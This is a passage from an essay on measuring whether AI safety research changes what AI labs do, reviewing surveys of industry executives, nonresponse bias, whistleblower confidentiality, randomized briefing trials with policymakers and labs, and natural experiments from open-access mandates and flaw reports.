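Mansfield's question has two features worth copying. It covers all of a firm's new products, including those that owed nothing to universities, so the answer is a rate rather than a list of successes. It is also about what would have happened without the research, and it sets a time limit, which most of the other methods don't do. The second column shows why the wording matters. In information processing, the industry closest to AI, more products had received substantial help from the research than had depended on it. Asking only whether research had "contributed"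 would have combined the two groups into one figure of 28%.

The answers are still executives' estimates, which some firms worked hard on and others gave only roughly. The executives thought the products in the first column would have taken at least nine years longer on average without the research. That is a bold claim, because it assumes nobody else would have made the same discoveries much sooner. Mansfield concedes that one can't completely rule out that company or government researchers would have filled the gap.

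Later surveys got broadly similar results. AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation* summarises Mansfield's update, which covered 77 firms from 1986 to 1994 and again found that more than 10% of new products and processes had depended on recent academic research. Beise and Stahl, in *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany*, surveyed 2,300 companies. Fewer than a tenth of the innovating firms had introduced anything between 1993 and 1995 that they wouldn't have developed without public research. These innovations made up about 5% of new-product sales.

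*Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) used another large survey to study how research reaches companies. In the 1994 Carnegie Mellon Survey, more than a thousand managers of industrial research and development (R&D) labs described where their projects came from. Public research was rarely the main source of new ideas. According to the journal publisher's summary, *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector* (INFORMS, 2002), 90% of respondents listed customers as a source of new projects and 74% listed their own firm's manufacturing operations. But public research helped firms finish existing projects about as often as it suggested new ones, so an evaluator who asks only where an idea came from would miss roughly half of the uses of public research.

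In *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D*, a talk on the same survey, Walsh (2001) reports that managers ranked publications highest among the channels, followed by informal contact with academics, conferences and consulting. Contracts, hiring, joint ventures, patents and licences ranked lower. The channels also tended to go together, because someone who reads an interesting paper may then call its author. So it may be a mistake to ask lab staff to choose between "I read the paper" and "I talked to the researcher".

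The low rank for hiring is surprising if people carry ideas between organisations. Managers may have thought of new recruits as employees rather than as a source of university research. Roach and Cohen found that labs where a larger share of scientists had doctorates reported using public research in more of their projects. They can't tell whether the scientists brought the research with them or were better at finding it.

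The same comparison gives a rare check on managers' answers. Across industries, the share of projects that managers said had used public research correlated at 0.87 with the share of patents that cited it. Between individual firms, the survey answers correlated with various citation measures at only 0.14 to 0.23, and the correlations fell further when the researchers compared firms within the same industry. Both measures show that biotechnology relies on public research more than most industries do, but they barely agree on which biotechnology firms rely on it most. Either measure could be wrong, but ranking OpenAI against Anthropic by surveying their staff would mean comparing individual firms, which is where the two measures disagree.

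### Officials and engineers

In *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas asked 155 people who made decisions about mental health services to assess summaries of research reports. These decision-makers cared about the quality of a study, whether it fitted what they already believed, and whether it offered practical direction or challenged existing policy. They could find a study more useful because it challenged current practice, which is mildly encouraging for safety researchers with unwelcome findings.

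In *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research* (2015), Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann summarised 571 papers from leading conferences and had 512 people at Microsoft rate them. Of the ratings, 71% were "essential" or "worthwhile". The ratings did not correlate with the papers' citation counts, so citations would not have helped predict which research Microsoft's staff valued.

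A similar survey of AI labs would be cheap, and safety researchers would learn which of their topics engineers consider pointless. But both studies measured demand for research, not its effects. An engineer can call a paper essential after reading a short summary and never think about it again.

An Australian interview method called SAGE comes closer to measuring effects because every question is about one document. Makkar, Brennan and colleagues described it in *The development of SAGE* (2016). The interviewer picks a health policy document that the official recently worked on and asks how the official looked for research, judged it and used it in that document. Assessors then score the interview alongside the document. An official who says that she "always looks at the evidence" has to explain what she looked at for that document, and the assessor can check whether it appears in the text.

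### How the answers go wrong

*Industrial R&D Laboratories*, a review of the surveys that followed Mansfield's, calls research managers the natural best source of information on research decisions. They are probably the best source available, but they can be wrong in several ways.

The executives Mansfield asked had to think back over a decade. AI staff wouldn't have to think as far back, but they make many more decisions in a year and could easily confuse the reasons for one launch with those for the next. After an incident, people also tend to remember having worried about the problem all along, even if they hadn't.

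Practitioners who want to look good may overstate how much research influenced them, since most professionals would rather say that they follow the evidence than that they copied a competitor. But they may also understate it, because a researcher may want credit for her own idea, and a lab's lawyers won't want staff to say that they had read a warning before something went wrong.

Practitioners may not know where an idea came from. An engineer who adds a test may have got the idea from a colleague, who got it from a talk that drew on a paper neither of them has heard of. She would honestly report that no research influenced her. It helps to ask several people about the same decision, and to ask each of them who told them about the idea.

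**Vague questions.** "Using" research can mean almost anything, and the results depend on which meaning the question picks out:

| Question | Who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the lab's projects use public research? | 1,246 American R&D labs | 52% of labs |
| What share of its projects used public research? | 676 of the labs, all with patents | 20% on average |
| What share of new products would have been impossible, or at least a year later, without recent academic research? | 76 major American firms | 11% on average |
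| Did the firm introduce anything that it wouldn't have developed without public research? | 2,300 German companies | Under 10% of innovating firms |

The first two rows come from the same survey, as Roach and Cohen report it. The samples in the other rows differ in size, country and date, so wording doesn't explain all of the variation. Still, someone arguing that industry depends on universities would quote 52%, and a sceptic would quote one of the last two rows.

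**People who don't reply.** This is the easiest bias to put a number on. Suppose an evaluator writes to 200 people at AI labs and asks whether safety research changed a decision they worked on in the past year. Fifty reply, and 30 of them say yes. The obvious headline is that research influenced 60% of staff, but that assumes the 150 who didn't reply would have answered in the same proportions. They might all have said no, or all have said yes:

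Lowest possible share = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

Highest possible share = (30 + 150) ÷ 200 = 90%

The true share could lie anywhere between these figures, even if everyone who replied remembered correctly and answered truthfully. The gap of 75 percentage points equals the share of people who didn't reply. Writing to 2,000 people and getting 500 replies would leave the gap just as wide, because the response rate would still be 25%.

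The extremes are unlikely, but the people who reply are probably unusual, since someone who reads safety papers is more likely to open an email about them. The evaluator could estimate how unusual they are by choosing 30 of the 150 at random and trying harder to reach them, with phone calls, introductions from colleagues and a shorter questionnaire. If all 30 eventually answered and six said yes, the evaluator could assume that about 20% of the 150, or another 30 people, would have said yes. The estimate for all 200, based on only 80 answers, would then be 60 ÷ 200, or 30%, give or take about ten points. This is half the original figure.

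Some survey majorities would remain even if everyone who didn't reply had disagreed. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) surveyed experts from labs, universities and civil society on what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied, and 50 of those (98%) agreed that labs should assess risks before deploying a model. If the other 41 had all replied and disagreed, the share would still be 54%. But agreement that labs should assess risks is weak evidence of whether research has ever led a lab to do so.

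The share of staff who say research influenced their work can differ from the share of decisions it influenced, even if the staff figure is accurate. For example, if 30 colleagues worked on the same launch, their 30 reports of influence might all describe a single change.

### What people at AI companies have reported

Researchers have already interviewed many AI practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 that involved people working in industry, on topics including safety, fairness, privacy and explainability. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments.

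The review finds that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI and do more of this work as a routine part of their jobs. Companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation methods. But staff often lack training and support from their organisation, and they find the tools don't suit their product or stage of development.

That last complaint may explain why some research goes unused. A sound, well-known method can still fail because nobody has adapted it to the way a product team works. If so, a safety organisation might gain more influence by paying an engineer to help a lab install an existing test than by publishing a new one.

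The review covers what practitioners do and what gets in their way, so it can't show how often a piece of research changed a particular decision. "Industry" also includes far more than the few companies that build frontier models. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, so the review barely covers labs such as Moonshot. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which probably helped them understand how companies operate but also meant they were partly assessing their own industry's progress.

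*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study, but it comes closer to the question of uptake. It reports interviews, held between November 2025 and January 2026, with five people who had built safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how often a model behaves unsafely. One worked in academia and four in industry. Their benchmarks covered topics such as bias, toxicity and mental health.

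The developers could say what their benchmarks were for, such as comparing models and holding companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone was using them that way, or at all. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but told the interviewers, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". He had meant to keep improving it but lost the incentive because he heard nothing back. Only one of the five had updated a benchmark since publishing it.

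The industry developers didn't rely on published benchmarks for their companies' decisions either. They described internal systems that drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These systems changed constantly as new problems appeared. One developer thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks for public relations.

Li and colleagues connect this to interviews that Hardy and colleagues published in 2025 with people who use benchmarks at work or have decided not to. The interviewees generally knew the weaknesses of public benchmarks and often considered the benchmarks insufficient for making decisions. Many companies had built internal tests that they thought were more relevant but rarely shared. So benchmark makers and potential users describe the same gap.

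Five interviews are too few to show how widely industry developers rely on published benchmarks. Even if half of them did, a random sample of four would include none who did one time in 16. The four interviewed weren't a random sample, because Li and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media. There are also clear exceptions, such as Anthropic's use of the LAB-Bench biology questions. Published tests may matter more for dangerous capabilities, where a lab wants a result that outsiders will recognise, than for toxicity, where it has millions of real conversations to learn from.

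The interviews could also have missed indirect influence. A company's internal test might borrow its categories of harm, or its way of scoring answers, from a published benchmark that the company never runs. Most of the prepared questions were about whether a benchmark still measures what it should as the world changes. None were about where the developers got the ideas for their internal tests, which a study of influence would need to ask.

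The most direct attempt to survey staff at frontier labs is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees. AIWI has opened it to anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The survey is about employees' concerns rather than the effect of safety research on labs. It asks what those concerns are, what stops employees from speaking up and how their companies assess the concerns they raise. AIWI plans to publish a report.

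AIWI's survey methods are more useful here than its questions. To keep out impostors without asking for names, AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer and looks for contradictory responses. Such screening is hard to do without undermining the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" on the survey's web page, but also explains there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation, such as recording how long an answer took but not where it came from, but a nervous employee might still close the page.

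### A survey that starts from decisions

A survey could borrow SAGE's approach and begin with a decision that the lab has already made public. For example, it could ask the people who prepared GPT-5's launch how they came to include a test for sycophancy. This would be better than asking "Has safety research influenced your work?", which would invite most of the errors described above.

The evaluator would list every change that a set of labs made to their system cards and safety frameworks over six months and draw 20 at random. To include rejected research, she would add ten prominent recommendations from outsiders that the labs hadn't visibly adopted. She would then find several people who worked on each decision, preferably in different roles, and contact them within a few weeks of the launch.

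| Question | Reason for asking |
| --- | --- |
| What led the team to make this change? | The answer comes before any mention of research, so the survey doesn't suggest one |
| Who raised the idea, and where had they come across it? | It catches conversations, new recruits and ideas borrowed from rivals |
| Which of these papers did you know before the decision? | The list includes a few papers that the team is unlikely to have seen, which reveals people who claim to know everything |
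| What else did the team consider, and why did it decide against it? | It brings out research that the lab took seriously but didn't use |
| Without the research you mentioned, would the team have made the same change within three months? | It adapts Mansfield's question to the pace of AI |
| Is there a dated message or document that you could check before answering? | It reduces errors of memory without asking anyone to hand over the document |

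The fifth question should offer more answers than yes or no, because the team might have made the change later or in a weaker form. It should also include "don't know", because it asks about something that never happened, and many respondents won't know and would otherwise guess. For the ten recommendations that led to no visible change, the evaluator would ask whether the team knew about them and what it decided.

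Starting from decisions also makes non-replies less of a problem, because one informed reply can be enough to learn something about a decision. If each person has a 25% chance of replying and the evaluator contacts three people about each decision, the chance of at least one reply is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. With five people, it rises to 76%. These figures assume that people decide independently whether to reply. If a lab's legal department tells everyone to ignore the survey, contacting more people won't help.

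A single reply is also weak evidence, since inventors on either side of a patent citation gave such different accounts of it. The results should therefore show how many decisions had two or more witnesses, and how often those witnesses agreed. Suppose the evaluator gets answers about 15 of the 20 changes. For six of them, two people separately name the same outside research and think the change would have come at least three months later without it. For the other nine, the answers are that outside research made no such difference. If those nine answers are right, the share of changes that depended on outside research is between 30% (6 of 20) and 55% (11 of 20), depending on the five changes without answers. That range is much narrower than 15% to 90%, and it describes changes in practice rather than members of staff.

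### Confidentiality and the fear of reprisals

Many people who could answer these questions have signed agreements not to discuss their work. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

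Ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't help a survey respondent much. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, they protect people who report violations of the law. An engineer who tells a university researcher that her team read a paper and ignored it is probably not reporting anything illegal.

A recent dispute will have made staff more cautious. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he lost his job over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Turner, Scorah and Koch, who advocate for AI whistleblowers, write in their opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that another of the three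 was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't judge who is right, but either way, an employee can see a risk in answering a stranger's questions about safety decisions.

Lab employees may fear penalties short of dismissal for answering an evaluator's questions. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post that draws on interviews with current and former lab employees, quotes one who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using the official reporting channels. Someone who fears a worse project or a slower promotion will probably delete the evaluator's email, and the evaluator will never learn why.

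Anonymity protects respondents less than it would in a big survey. One estimate from 2025 put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15, and perhaps three of them would know why the company added a given test. If a report said that "an OpenAI employee" had called a safeguard cosmetic, the company could probably guess who had said it. So the evaluator should publish only the combined results from several labs, and ask only about decisions that are already public. An organisation with no stake in the findings should hold the answers and delete any names once it has checked them.

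For the most sensitive questions, there is an old technique that protects people even from the evaluator. Each respondent secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the evaluator can still work out the overall share:

True share = 2 × (share who answered "yes") − 1

If 40 of 50 people answer "yes" to "Has your team rejected a safeguard mainly because of its cost?", the estimated share is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 60%. The protection makes the estimate less precise, raising the margin of error with 50 replies from about 14 percentage points to about 22. The method also doesn't reveal which safeguard the team rejected or who recommended it, so it can only supplement interviews.

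The alternative is to get the lab's permission. Mansfield wrote to the chairmen of the 76 firms he studied and, sometimes after long negotiation, got data from every one of them. A lab could sign a waiver in which it lists the decisions its staff may discuss and promises not to punish anyone for their answers. This would remove most of the legal risk and probably raise the response rate. But it would also let the lab choose which decisions went on the list, and employees who know management has approved the survey may repeat the company's account. To limit both problems, the evaluator should draw the decisions at random before approaching the lab and publish how many the lab struck out. She should also put the same questions to people who have since left, if the waiver covers them too.

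## Experiments and natural experiments

In a survey, lab staff can only guess whether they would have made the same change without a piece of research. An experiment compares labs that were told about the research with labs that weren't. Suppose there were 100 labs, and researchers briefed 50 of them, chosen at random, on the language paper. A year later, 30 of the briefed labs and 20 of the others test their safeguards in many languages. The two groups differed at the start only by chance, so the second group shows roughly what the first would have done without the briefing. The estimated effect of the briefing is 10 labs in 50, or 20 percentage points.

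With contribution analysis and process tracing, the evaluator has to think of every rival explanation. Random assignment avoids this because influences such as new laws and customer complaints should affect both groups about equally, even if the evaluator doesn't know about them. But the experiment can't show which ten labs changed because of the briefing, since they look just like the 20 that would have changed anyway.

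### Trials with policymakers

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether research changes what governments do. At a convention in 2016, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session. The presenter described studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. In the control group, 31.7% did. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

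Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they tended to be younger and better educated than those who stayed away. Comparing them with everyone else would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones and scaled up the result:

Effect of attending = difference in adoption ÷ difference in attendance

Dividing the gap in adoption (about four percentage points) by the gap in attendance (about 38 points) gives an estimated effect of attendance of roughly ten points. Even with data from 1,465 municipalities, the standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points.

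The result can also be used to estimate how often an impact case study would mislead. If the mayors who attended the session would otherwise have sent reminders at the same rate as the control group, about 42% of them sent reminders, and three-quarters of those would have done so anyway. A case study crediting the session for the reminders in one of these municipalities would therefore be wrong three times out of four.

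Hjort and colleagues measured beliefs as well as policy. In a separate experiment, 764 officials estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores, then saw the results of a real study. On average they moved their estimates towards its result, and they gave more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter didn't move at all. That experiment covered only a few minutes, but in the trial with mayors, the session still made beliefs about reminder letters more accurate over a year later, including among tax officials who hadn't attended.

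The trial can't show that the evidence persuaded anyone, because recommending the letters without it might have worked as well. Letters are also cheap and uncontroversial, while a lab would find it much harder to delay a launch.

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to meet researchers who worked on child and family policy or only to receive public research materials. They mainly measured the language of the bills these offices introduced. Over six months, 23.3% more of the offices in the first group introduced child and family bills containing research language. Their staff also rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for deciding policy directly.

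A bill could count as using research if it cited a study or merely called for new ones. The trial didn't measure whether the bills passed or improved in content. The team was also testing its own outreach programme. The equivalent for labs would be to brief a safety team and then count how often the next system card mentions research, but the lab might add those mentions purely out of courtesy.

### Knowing what works and doing it

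American cities have often failed to adopt improvements they had tested themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in which 30 cities tested new wording or formats for letters, emails and other messages. The cities wanted, for example, to get more people to pay a fine or apply for a police job. The researchers asked each department what it now sent out, and found that cities had adopted the new version after 20 of the trials, or 27%.

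| Type of trial | Share adopted |
| --- | --- |
| The new version did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but not by a statistically significant amount | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| The city had not sent this kind of message before | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The city already sent one and had changed it for the trial | 67% (14 of 21) |

Strong evidence made surprisingly little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They were much more likely to adopt changes to something they already did, such as sending a letter, probably because someone already had that job. Of the 15 staff who mentioned their trial's results, 14 remembered them correctly, so ignorance doesn't seem to have been the main problem. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made the change a priority.

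This study followed up on earlier trials and did not randomize which cities already had a letter, so other differences could explain part of the gap. The gap remained after controlling for many features of the cities and trials. If labs work similarly, a researcher may have more success improving a test that a lab already runs than proposing a new one.

Companies can also be slow to adopt things that would benefit them. DellaVigna and colleagues cite an earlier study of 132 football makers in Pakistan, in which only 14% took up a more efficient way of making balls. This weakens the argument that a lab would soon have adopted any profitable safety technique on its own.

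### When access changes for outside reasons

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes who gets the research, and the evaluator compares people the event affected with people it didn't. In 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of American medical research, began requiring the work it funded to be free to read online. Bryan and Ozcan (2021), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, estimate that this raised the share of NIH-funded articles that were free to read by 50 percentage points. Patents then cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often.

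A simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't be enough, because patents might have started citing all research more often. The usual solution is to subtract the change in a comparison group:

Effect = change in affected articles − change in similar unaffected articles

If citations rose by 30% for funded articles and by 10% for similar unfunded ones, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points. This assumes that, without the funding, citations would have risen at the same rate in both groups. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, companies had become more interested in the diseases that the NIH happened to fund.

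Under a second mandate, the US Department of Energy made its 17 national laboratories publish without a paywall from 2014. *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Scientific Research and Technological Development* (Probst, Lohmann and colleagues, 2023) found that patents used the affected articles 42% more on average. Some of the increase in both studies may come from patent lawyers, who can also find free articles more easily when they need something to cite. Still, the studies are good evidence that companies use more research when it is easier to get.

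AI safety papers are mostly free already, so evaluators would need some other change in access to study. Suppose a budget dispute closed a government testing institute for a month, after it had briefed three labs but before it could brief three others. The timing would have nothing to do with how receptive the labs were, so comparing the two groups could be informative, though six labs would give only a rough answer. If a lab cancelled its own briefing because it wasn't interested, the comparison would be useless.

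### Reported flaws and dated fixes

A flaw report can provide causal evidence without a control group, because the chain from research to change is short. CAISI's testers told OpenAI about flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Suppose OpenAI would otherwise have taken 60 days on average to find and fix them, with the same chance of a fix each day. The chance of an unrelated fix on the first day after the report would be about one in 60. A coincidence is therefore unlikely, but the quick fix doesn't show how long OpenAI would have taken without the report.

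Testers could measure how often labs fix reported flaws by logging every report, including those a lab ignores. For each report, they would record the severity of the flaw, the date of any fix, and whether the fix also stops slightly different attacks.

Randomizing when people receive a report can help estimate how much it speeds up their response. After the Heartbleed bug became public in 2014, security researchers warned a random half of the operators of vulnerable servers nine days before the rest. Eight days after the first warnings, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the group that hadn't yet been warned. Both groups later reached about 57%. By then they had all received a warning, so the experiment can't show how many would never have acted without one.

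Public audits also produce changes that can be dated, but over months. The Gender Shades audit found that software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women more often than that of other people. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the three companies' software again in *Actionable Auditing*. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

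The auditors didn't choose the companies at random, so the two groups aren't true treatment and control groups. Amazon and Kairos also had no earlier measurement, so they could have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The fixes may also have been narrow. In a later audit, reported in *Saving Face* (2020), Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities on gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. An evaluator who repeats only the original test could mistake a fix for that one task for a general improvement.

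### Why ten labs are too few

The obvious experiment is to brief some labs on a finding and not others. Suppose researchers brief five of ten labs, and a year later four of the briefed labs have adopted the recommended test, compared with one of the other five. Chance could explain this gap. If briefings had no effect and five labs were going to adopt the test anyway, 26 of the 252 equally likely ways to choose which five to brief would produce a gap at least this large in favour of briefing. That is a probability of about 10%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

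It is better to randomly assign findings than labs, because the sample size is then the number of findings, however few labs there are. Researchers could take 80 published findings, each recommending a specific test or safeguard, and sort them into 40 pairs with similar topics, costs and importance. For each pair, a coin toss would decide which finding they brief all ten labs on now and which they leave until next year. Coders who don't know the results of the coin tosses would then check which findings at least one lab had visibly used before the second round of briefings.

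The table gives the approximate chance that each experiment would detect a real effect at the 5% level, if 20% of unbriefed labs or findings lead to adoption and each case is independent:

| Design | Briefing raises adoption to 60% | Briefing raises adoption to 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten labs, five of them briefed | 14% | 1% |
| 80 findings, 40 of them briefed | 97% | 19% |

The second design would almost certainly detect the larger effect, but it would usually miss an effect of ten points, the size that Hjort and colleagues estimated. Detecting an effect of that size four times in five would take about 500 findings. A null result from 80 findings would therefore rule out a large effect of briefings but not a modest one.

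Both designs measure the effect of a briefing, not of the research itself, because labs can still read findings they aren't briefed on. A funder could get closer to the effect of research by choosing among equally rated proposals by lottery, then checking whether labs later adopted more of what the winners had proposed than of what the losers had. That would take years, and other teams might do the losing projects anyway.

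### Spillover, delay and slow effects

Labs watch each other and hire each other's staff. If half of the unbriefed labs hear about a finding from briefed ones and respond the same way, a true effect of 40 points will look like 20. Briefing every lab on the same findings avoids this problem. Staggering briefings across teams within one lab makes it worse, because colleagues talk and may share the same launch process. Staggering would work best for teams on separate products, with weeks rather than months between briefings.

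Assigning findings creates a different problem, because the findings may compete for a lab's attention. Suppose a lab has time to add ten tests a year. Without briefings, it would choose five from each half of the list, but after briefings on one half, it chooses eight from that half and two from the other. The experiment would show a large effect even though the lab still added only ten tests. Evaluators should therefore also check whether the total rose from earlier years.

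Delaying a safety finding could hurt people. If researchers discover that a released model gives working instructions for a weapon, they should tell every affected lab immediately and abandon the experiment. Briefing labs in random order is easier to defend when the findings are already public and the researchers can't brief every lab at once. Researchers could also give every lab the information and randomise only extra help, such as an engineer who spends two weeks installing the test. No lab would have to wait for a warning, and the experiment would address the obstacle that seems to have mattered more in American cities than a lack of evidence.

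Experiments are least useful for ideas that spread slowly. A briefing might make a lab's staff more suspicious of clean test results in general, which could change how they handle briefed and unbriefed findings alike. Comparing the two groups of findings would then show no effect, even if the briefing had changed the lab's work more than any single test could. Following the labs for longer would help only a little, because by then the researchers would have briefed the labs on the other half of the list.
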